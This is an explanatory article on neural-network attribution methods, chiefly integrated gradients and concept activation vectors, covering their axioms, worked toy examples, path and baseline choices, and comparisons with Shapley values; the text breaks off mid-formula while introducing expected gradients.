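# Integrated gradients and concept activation vectors: what they show about a model's predictions, and how to judge them

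## Explaining a prediction by its inputs or by concepts

Integrated gradients and concept activation vectors are two methods for explaining the predictions of trained neural networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which assigns a share of the prediction to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how a prediction changes when the network's internal state moves in the direction of a property people can name, such as stripes.

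People want such explanations because a network can give right answers for bad reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known example from earlier work, in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. High accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed that the classifier was relying on the snow.

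### A classifier, its layers and its gradients

GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as zebra and fire engine, makes a convenient example, since both founding papers tried their method on it. A photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Each input number is a feature. (In other models a feature may be a word or a blood pressure reading.) The network passes the list through a series of layers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and puts the results through a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. With three layers the whole computation is

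f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the list of features, the Ws are the weights, the bs are the constants and φ is the non-linear function. GoogLeNet has more layers than this, but the principle is the same.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs, and the weights then stay fixed. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given photograph. The last layer computes one number per class, called the logit or class score, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

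A gradient is a rate of change. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.002, the gradient of the zebra score with respect to that pixel is about 0.2. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and also for the activations of any layer in between. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's coefficient, which is the same for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient the natural analogue of a coefficient for a deep network. But a deep network's gradient differs from one photograph to the next, and it describes only the effect of very small changes.

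### Where the credit falls, and which property earns it

Suppose GoogLeNet labels a photograph "zebra". An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. For a photograph, these numbers can be drawn as a saliency map, in which the pixels that contributed most are brightest. If the bright pixels lie on the animal's flank, the map shows that this part of the photograph contributed most. But the flank is striped, black and white, and full of sharp edges, and it belongs to something shaped like a horse. The map could look the same whichever of those properties raised the score.

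A concept method starts from a property, such as "striped". The analyst collects photographs of striped things, which need not include zebras, and a set of random photographs, then finds a direction in one layer's activations that separates the two sets. This direction is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped". If moving the activation along it raises the zebra score, the output responds to stripes, or at least to whatever the vector captures from the examples. The method does not map which parts of the animal mattered, and it gives no result for properties the analyst did not test. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the difference as one of vocabulary, with concepts replacing the raw features of the data.

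The two methods also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as every photograph of a zebra. Integrated gradients is local. TCAV is global, because its final score is a share of all the inputs in a class. Kim and colleagues thought being local was a serious weakness of saliency maps. If the ears are brighter in one of two cat maps, a reader still cannot tell how much ears matter to the class "cat", and has to go through the pictures one by one. However, a method's scope does not depend on whether it uses inputs or concepts. TCAV builds its score from conceptual sensitivities, each of which is calculated for a single photograph, and there are also global measures of feature importance.

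A concept's importance for a whole class is easily confused with its importance for a single prediction. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a model whose last step is a weighted sum of concept readings. The weight between "striped" and "zebra" gives the concept's global importance for the class. The reading for one photograph is, on its own, a misleading guide to the concept's importance there, because even a strong reading adds nothing to the sum if its weight is zero.

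### Other attribution methods

Integrated gradients has many rivals, and experiments usually test several side by side. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and describe many such methods, among them these eight:

- The plain gradient scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, with or without the sign.
- Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's own value.
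- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the photograph, each with a little random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but also sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, so it cannot show evidence against a class.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activation is a stack of coarse maps of the image; it weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part.
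- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total the same.
- LIME hides parts of the input in many random combinations, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, whose coefficients become the attribution.
- SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature joins the features already present, and averages over all the orders in which they could join, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game.

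All eight methods can produce a coloured picture of the same zebra, and the pictures can look alike even though the numbers behind them measure different things.

### Four questions that one picture seems to answer

Readers tend to take a saliency map or a concept score as the answer to four questions at once: whether a piece of information is present in the network, whether the output responds to it, how much it contributed to this prediction, and what would happen if it were changed.

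A toy zebra detector is enough to show how the two kinds of explanation differ. Its three input features measure stripes, a horse-like body and grass, and its only hidden layer copies all three. Its zebra score is the stripe reading, capped at 1, multiplied by the body reading, so grass has no effect on the score. One photograph has readings of 2 for stripes, 1 for body and 1 for grass, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1.

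| Question | Stripes | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: can one read it off the hidden layer? | yes | yes | yes |
| Response: what is the gradient of the score? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution: what share does integrated gradients assign, compared with an input of all zeros? | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Change: what happens to the score if the reading drops to zero? | falls by 1 | falls by 1 | nothing |

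The rows of the table give different values for stripes, but none of the numbers is an error. The gradient is zero because the stripe reading is already past the cap, so a slightly fainter coat would still score 1. Removing the stripes entirely, however, takes the score to 0. Integrated gradients gives the stripes a quarter of the credit because it adds up gradients along a path of intermediate inputs, and the stripe reading reaches the cap halfway along that path and stops affecting the score. The shares in the contribution row sum to the score. The two drops in the last row sum to twice the score because the detector needs both stripes and body, so removing either one takes the score to 0.

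The standard way to test whether a layer's activations contain information about a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on language networks in which probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even when the network could not use it for its task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available information and information the model uses as well established. The distinction matters for TCAV because its concept vectors come from the same kind of classifier. A classifier that separates striped from random photographs very accurately shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes them. To measure whether the prediction responds to the concept, TCAV has to take a gradient along the vector.

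*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, whereas a person usually wants to know the effect of removing something or changing it a lot. The gradient approximates that effect well only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, and the user of a finished model may have no way to check that. In the toy detector, the approximation fails completely for stripes.

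Measuring how much a feature contributed to a prediction requires a baseline, which is a reference input to compare with, and a rule for dividing the difference in output when several features acted together. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and gives little information about the model. This seems right, so a claim such as "the stripes contributed a quarter" is incomplete without the baseline and the rule.

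People most often want to know whether a prediction would change if the input were different, and an attribution is not designed to answer that. Wang and colleagues treat this question separately, under counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small, meaningful change to the input that would change the prediction. An analyst can edit the photograph, run the network again and compare the scores, but it is hard to decide what "no stripes" should look like. Painting the flank grey removes the stripes but also produces a photograph unlike any in the training data, so part of the drop in score may come from how unusual the edited image is. Subtracting the "striped" direction from an activation raises a similar doubt, because the network may never produce the resulting activation on its own.

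Researchers often blur these distinctions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims about the insides of models, drawn from 50 papers. It graded both the evidence and the wording of the claims on a three-step scale taken from the study of causation: what goes together with what, what an intervention does, and what would have happened in a particular case. About half the claims used words, such as "encodes", that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute this more to loose terminology than to bad findings. Claims about presence belong on the lowest step. Claims about response and change need an intervention, if only a tiny one, and a claim about what would have happened to this particular zebra belongs on the top step. Contribution has no step of its own, because it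 depends on a rule for sharing credit as well as on what the network does.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend input attribution for debugging and a first audit, and concept vectors for auditing and for finding where a network holds some information. In their view, concept vectors do not generally give causal evidence of what a concept does in the computation unless the analyst also intervenes.

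### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Integrated gradients and TCAV are both post hoc methods, so they explain a network after training without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree or a concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each of a fixed set of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores. A zebra classifier, for example, would first score an image for "striped" and "hooved". Barez and colleagues explain that the designer must list the concepts in advance, and that accuracy suffers if the list leaves out something useful. Some later versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information bypass the named concepts, but this also allows unnamed information to leak in.

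Kim and colleagues chose the post hoc route because someone with an accurate working model may not want to build a new one. Madsen and colleagues argue that this saves less than it appears to. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so nothing in it makes the internal variables line up with concepts or ensures that the model's output is meaningful when a feature is removed. Post hoc methods therefore look for a structure that training was not designed to create.

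Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters, has a layer of concepts just before its output, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a separately reported remainder. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, which is good evidence that a model can be readable and still perform well, at least at this size. The sum shows how much each concept contributed because the model uses it to compute the output. But a concept's label may describe only part of the information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone who edited that variable could still use the arithmetic to predict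 the effect on the output correctly, but would learn from the name only part of what the edit had changed.

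## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind them

In the toy zebra detector, the gradient for stripes was zero although the score depended on them. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same failure with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving from the baseline x = 0 to the input x = 2 raises the output by 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since 2 × 0 = 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

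Deleting features one at a time can also miss their effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a deletion test would score both as irrelevant, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

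### The formula, and one attribution by hand

Integrated gradients gets past the flat region because its path starts at the baseline. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between the baseline x′ and the input x. It equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. If the baseline is a black image, the points in between are dimmer copies of the photograph. The gradient for feature i at each point is ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the feature's change from its baseline value. Multiplying the average gradient by this change gives an amount of change in the network's output, so the attribution has the same units as the output.

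For the one-ReLU network, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

A computer approximates the integral by sampling. Four steps, each sampled at its midpoint, give:

| α | Point on the line (2α) | Gradient |
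|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average is 1/2 and the attribution is again exactly 1, partly by luck, because the kink at x = 1 falls between two steps. The formula in the 2017 paper instead samples the far end of each step, which gives the points 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The second point is on the kink, where software usually sets the gradient to 0, so the estimate is 0.5. With 100 steps, the same formula gives 0.98.

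### Running the method on a network

In practice the procedure is short:

1. Choose a baseline and the output to explain, usually the score of the predicted class.
2. Create m inputs at equal intervals on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each of them.
4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the baseline.
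6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are not close, increase m and start again.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. The comparison in step 6 tests only the numerical integration. For a photograph, they then combined the attributions of each pixel's three colour values to draw the saliency map.

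"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" tests the method on five kinds of network. Most of the results are maps that look sensible, such as one that marks the edges of lesions in a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina. Two results revealed something new about a model. A classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that screens molecules for drug activity, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that the network could not distinguish atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind. The molecule result is better evidence for the method than any of the maps, because this inspection confirmed what the attributions had suggested.

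### Why the authors started from axioms

Earlier researchers mostly judged attribution methods by experiment. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the score might drop merely because the altered image is unusual, as with the zebra's grey-painted flank. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. But the surroundings can be useful evidence, as when a leaf helps to identify a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a bad result could come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and they could not think of an experiment that would separate the three.

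So they wrote down properties that any attribution ought to have and looked for a method that had them. This removes one source of doubt, provided the properties are the right ones. Write A(F) for the list of attributions that a method gives for network F at input x with baseline x′, and Aᵢ(F) for the entry of feature i. The axioms are:

| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 |
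| Sensitivity (b), or "dummy" | If F does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ(F) = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A(F) = A(G) |
| Linearity | A(aF + bG) = aA(F) + bA(G) for any numbers a and b |
| Completeness | A₁(F) + … + Aₙ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) |

Designers of new methods still check them against this list of axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its variant, which accounts for how the features depend on one another, satisfies every axiom but one, and explains why that one fails.

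### Is each axiom reasonable?

Sensitivity (a) is hard to reject, because if only one feature changed and the output changed, that feature deserves some of the credit. The plain gradient fails this axiom because of saturation. Guided Backpropagation fails it for the same reason and also because it discards negative signals. For example, in the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with x₁ fixed above 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1. The signal for x₂ is negative, so Guided Backpropagation always gives x₂ an attribution of zero.

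Some well-known methods violate Sensitivity (b), even though it seems an equally modest requirement. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The fitted model ignored seven of them. One version of the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, still gave those seven non-zero attributions, because it treats a feature as absent by averaging over training patients who match on the other features, and the measurements are correlated. Someone auditing a model for discrimination could conclude from such numbers that the model uses a patient's sex when it does not. A correlated measurement does carry information about the prediction, as a defender of the method could reply, but that information comes from correlations in the data and doesn't show whether the model uses the measurement,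 which is what the auditor wants to know.

Implementation invariance is more debatable. The reason for it is that training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the credit for a prediction depended on which weights came out. Here is a second way to write the network from the Guided Backpropagation example:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

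The networks f and g give the same output for every input. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, its basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on the gradients of the function as a whole. DeepLIFT is faster, since it needs only one backward pass.

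Because integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, its attributions cannot reveal how a network reaches its output. If one network recognises zebras by first detecting stripes and another computes the same scores in a different way, the method returns the same attributions for both. This is useful to someone who wants to know which inputs mattered, but it rules the method out for someone who wants to know the mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the logic a network uses or the interactions between features.

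The case for linearity comes from ensembles. If a final score is the average of two models' scores, its attributions should naturally be the average of the two models' attributions. Linearity is more a convenience than a principle, and it applies only to the quantity the analyst chose to explain. A class probability is not a linear function of the class scores, so its attributions can't be found by simply adding the attributions for the scores.

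Symmetry means that features with the same role and the same values get the same credit. The axiom is uncontroversial but rarely applies directly, because hardly any two pixels are exactly interchangeable in a trained network. It has mainly been used in arguments about which integration path to choose.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness matters most when people use the model's output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates an insurance premium from a person's credit record, where dividing the whole premium among the record's entries is useful. In their molecule example, completeness let them report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

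The proof takes a few lines. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the network's output at the point α on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

If we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

The 2017 paper stated this for any function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0. Their corrected proof requires that the output never change by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for common networks.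 It also requires the network to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

The second condition can fail in an ordinary network. Take max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the line between them has x₁ = x₂, where the gradient does not exist. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the function is written. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software sets the ReLU's gradient at zero to 0, the attributions are 0 and 1. Written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the same function gives 1 and 0. Both answers satisfy completeness but violate symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance. Two equally bright pixels that feed a maximum are enough to cause this when the baseline is black.

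Completeness also gives integrated gradients sensitivity (a). The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so if only one feature differs, it must receive the whole difference in output. Completeness does not imply sensitivity (a) for every attribution method, although the 2017 paper presented the implication as general. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) explains this. For instance, a method that always gave the whole difference to the first feature would be complete, but it would fail sensitivity (a) whenever a change in only the second feature changed the output.

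### Paths and cost sharing

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(α) that starts at x′ and ends at x, a path method gives feature i the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i moves. The completeness proof works for every such path, given the same conditions, and so do implementation invariance, linearity and sensitivity (b).

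The path still affects the attributions. Let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the attributions sum to 1. If x₁ changes first, x₂ gets all the credit, because the output rises only while x₂ is changing. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all the credit. On the straight line, each gets 1/2. Lerma and Lucas show that if the path is drawn in the unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the area under it is the attribution of x₁ and the area above it is the attribution of x₂.

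Economists had studied the same formula for decades. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers place demands on a shared project and must divide its total cost, F, which is a function of their demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974 that is identical to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero demand. It extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link by cutting each feature into many tiny pieces and adding the pieces in random order. With enough pieces, almost every order increases all the features at nearly the same pace, so the path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of each feature's pieces then add up to that feature's integrated gradient.

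### Where the Shapley value gives a different answer

The ordinary Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its input value in one jump. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives them attributions of 1 and 0. For the Shapley value, each feature is changed from 0 to its final value in turn. The first change has no effect because the other feature is still at zero, so the second feature gets the full 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/2.

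Sundararajan and colleagues thought the preference between these results somewhat subjective. Crediting x₁ alone makes sense if the aim is to find the bottleneck, since a slightly larger x₂ would not have helped. Shrikumar and colleagues take the other side. The basic rule of their own DeepLIFT also gives everything to the smaller input, and they warn that this can hide the fact that both inputs matter. They are right about this example, because setting x₂ to zero would take the output to zero. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function at the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each.)

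Integrated gradients works better for other functions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the total to divide is 216. Integrated gradients gives the features 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives them 170 and 46. The output depends only on the sum of the two features, so dividing the total in proportion to their values seems fairer.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a more extreme example, the function x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ at the input (2, 2). The Shapley value divides the credit equally. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100 parts in 101, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this more equitable. It looks less equitable at the input (1, 1000), where the output is 1,000 and integrated gradients gives about 990 to x₁ and 10 to x₂, because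 the shares depend on the exponents and not on the input values.

Sundararajan and colleagues also chose integrated gradients because it takes less computation. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them from baseline to photograph one at a time, in even a single order, takes 10,000 calls to the network. The intermediate images mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, and may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred calls and uses dimmed versions of the whole photograph, although these may be unusual inputs too.

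### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argued in two steps that integrated gradients is unique. It first claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims turned out to be false as written.

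The statement about path methods came from a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. His theorem assumes that cost is zero when demand is zero, varies smoothly, and never falls when a demand grows, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have kinks, their outputs can fall as an input grows, and their attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that these differences affect whether the theorem carries over to neural networks.

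Their counterexample is again F = x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points. The method uses a path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 as x₁ increases and falls by 1 as x₂ returns to 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets −1, even though x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. Yet this method satisfies all four axioms. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature never moves away from its final value, and no average of monotone paths can give a negative attribution here.

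To repair the result, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. This is easy to accept, since in that case no feature has pulled the output down. The methods that satisfy it along with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. This part of cost-sharing theory therefore carries over to smooth functions, and to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms alone permit anything other than averages of path methods in general.

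A family of methods remains, including the Shapley value, which averages over all the paths that switch one feature at a time and also preserves symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, so their uniqueness claim was always limited to methods that use a single path.

Even among those it fails. Lerma and Lucas observed that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value, and that in every other case the path is free to bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example, in which feature i follows

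γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

On Lerma and Lucas's path, two features that change by the same amount between baseline and input change at the same rate, so symmetry holds. But the path bends when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1/2). For x₁x₂, it gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 each. Lerma and Lucas called their path artificial and saw no reason to use it. However, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) bends the path to reduce noise in the attributions, and includes a proof that its method preserves symmetry.

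The 2017 claim still appears in the literature. Sarpong and Commey say the original axioms single out integrated gradients "within the attribution classes considered in the cited papers", but they don't mention the counterexamples.

### Axioms that do single it out

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four results that hold:

| Compared with | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
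| All methods that use a baseline | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) functions only | the exponent rule for products of powers, continuity under approximation by polynomials |

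Affine scale invariance means that attributions stay the same when the units change. For example, they should not change if an engineer adapts a model to take a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. This is the easiest of the extra axioms to defend, and the bent path violates it because the bend depends on distances, which depend on units. The proof that the path must be straight starts by rescaling any input to all ones and its baseline to all zeros, so the path must have the same shape in every case. Between all zeros and all ones, every feature has the same starting value and the same final value, so symmetry forces the features to move together in a straight line.

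Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Sundararajan and Najmi had used it in an earlier uniqueness claim, whose proof had the same gap as the 2017 proof. The axiom makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning, where models seldom add together features such as blood pressure and age.

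Under symmetric monotonicity, if one function responds to feature i no more strongly than another function responds to feature j at every point between the baseline and the input, then feature i may not receive more credit per unit moved than feature j. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the gradients for the two features are equal everywhere, so their credit per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives both features 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives them 34 and 46. The axiom is attractive, but it already contains most of the idea that credit should follow the gradient. The exponent rule is even closer to assuming the conclusion, because it states the attributions that integrated gradients produces for products of powers.

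The uniqueness theorems are therefore a reason to use integrated gradients only for someone who wants the extra axiom, and other extra axioms lead to other methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and note that in cost sharing no rule can have every desirable property. One property that Sundararajan and Najmi list is demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it does not reduce its attribution. The Shapley value with a baseline has this property, but integrated gradients does not. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₂ fixed at 3 and a baseline of zeros, raising x₁ from 2.9 to 3.1 cuts its integrated gradients attribution from 2.9 to 0, because the method attributes the whole output to the smaller feature, which is now x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

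## How the choice of baseline and path changes the answer

The axioms don't specify which baseline to use. The function F = x₁x₂ shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline and the path. At the input (2, 3), its output is 6.

On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0), x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α. The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, and x₁ increases by 2, so its attribution is 3. The gradient for x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ increases by 3, so its attribution is also 3.

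If the baseline is (0, 3) instead, only x₁ changes. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 along the whole path, so x₁ gets an attribution of 6 and x₂ gets 0. If the path starts from (0, 0) but raises x₁ first, x₂ gets all of the attribution, as in the earlier example at (1, 1).

| Baseline | Path | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | straight line | 6 | 0 |
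| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 6 |

Every row sums to 6, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one over another. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, but both baselines in the table have an output of exactly zero. The output is also zero at (0, b) for every b, and the straight line from that baseline gives x₁ an attribution of 3 + b and x₂ an attribution of 3 − b. An analyst could therefore get any split of the 6 by choosing b.

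### What a baseline stands for

A trained network needs a value for every feature, so an analyst cannot leave a pixel out. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, trace this difficulty to the method's origins in game theory, where it is clear what leaving a player out of a coalition means. A network has no equivalent state for a feature, so the baseline has to represent a missing one.

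People use "baseline" in at least three senses. A baseline can represent absence, as a black image represents no light. It can be neutral, an input for which the model favors no class. Or it can be a deliberately chosen contrast, such as the same patient's data from a year earlier.

A baseline that seems to represent missing information may be far from neutral. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of all zeros would represent a patient with fatally low blood sugar. If a real patient had a reading of 0, integrated gradients would attribute none of the model's prediction of danger to blood sugar, because the reading would equal its baseline value.

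With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero credit however strongly the network responds to them, because they match the baseline. When Sturmfels and colleagues explained a correct "killer whale" prediction this way, the black parts of the whale got no credit. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. The method is designed to give no credit to missing features, but a black baseline treats the whale's black skin as missing even though it is in the image.

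### Black, blurred, random and real baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives for images, and each has its own weakness:

| Baseline | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | set every pixel to black, or to another colour | blind to that colour |
| Maximum distance | push each pixel to whichever extreme is farther from its value | carries much information about the original image |
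| Blurred | smooth the photograph heavily | favours edges and fine texture, because flat areas hardly change |
| Uniform noise | give each pixel a random value | blind to pixels that happen to match |
| Gaussian noise | add random noise to the photograph itself | also blind to chance matches |
| Training data | use another photograph from the training set | brings in whatever that photograph shows |

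Preprocessing can change the baseline without anyone noticing. Many programs use zeros as the baseline, but if preprocessing has subtracted the average from each feature, zeros represent the average input rather than an empty one. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that gradient times input has the same hidden reference, although the user doesn't supply a baseline.

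The natural remedy for chance matches is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, a method from Gabriel Erion and colleagues, does this with a distribution D of baselines, usually the training set:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

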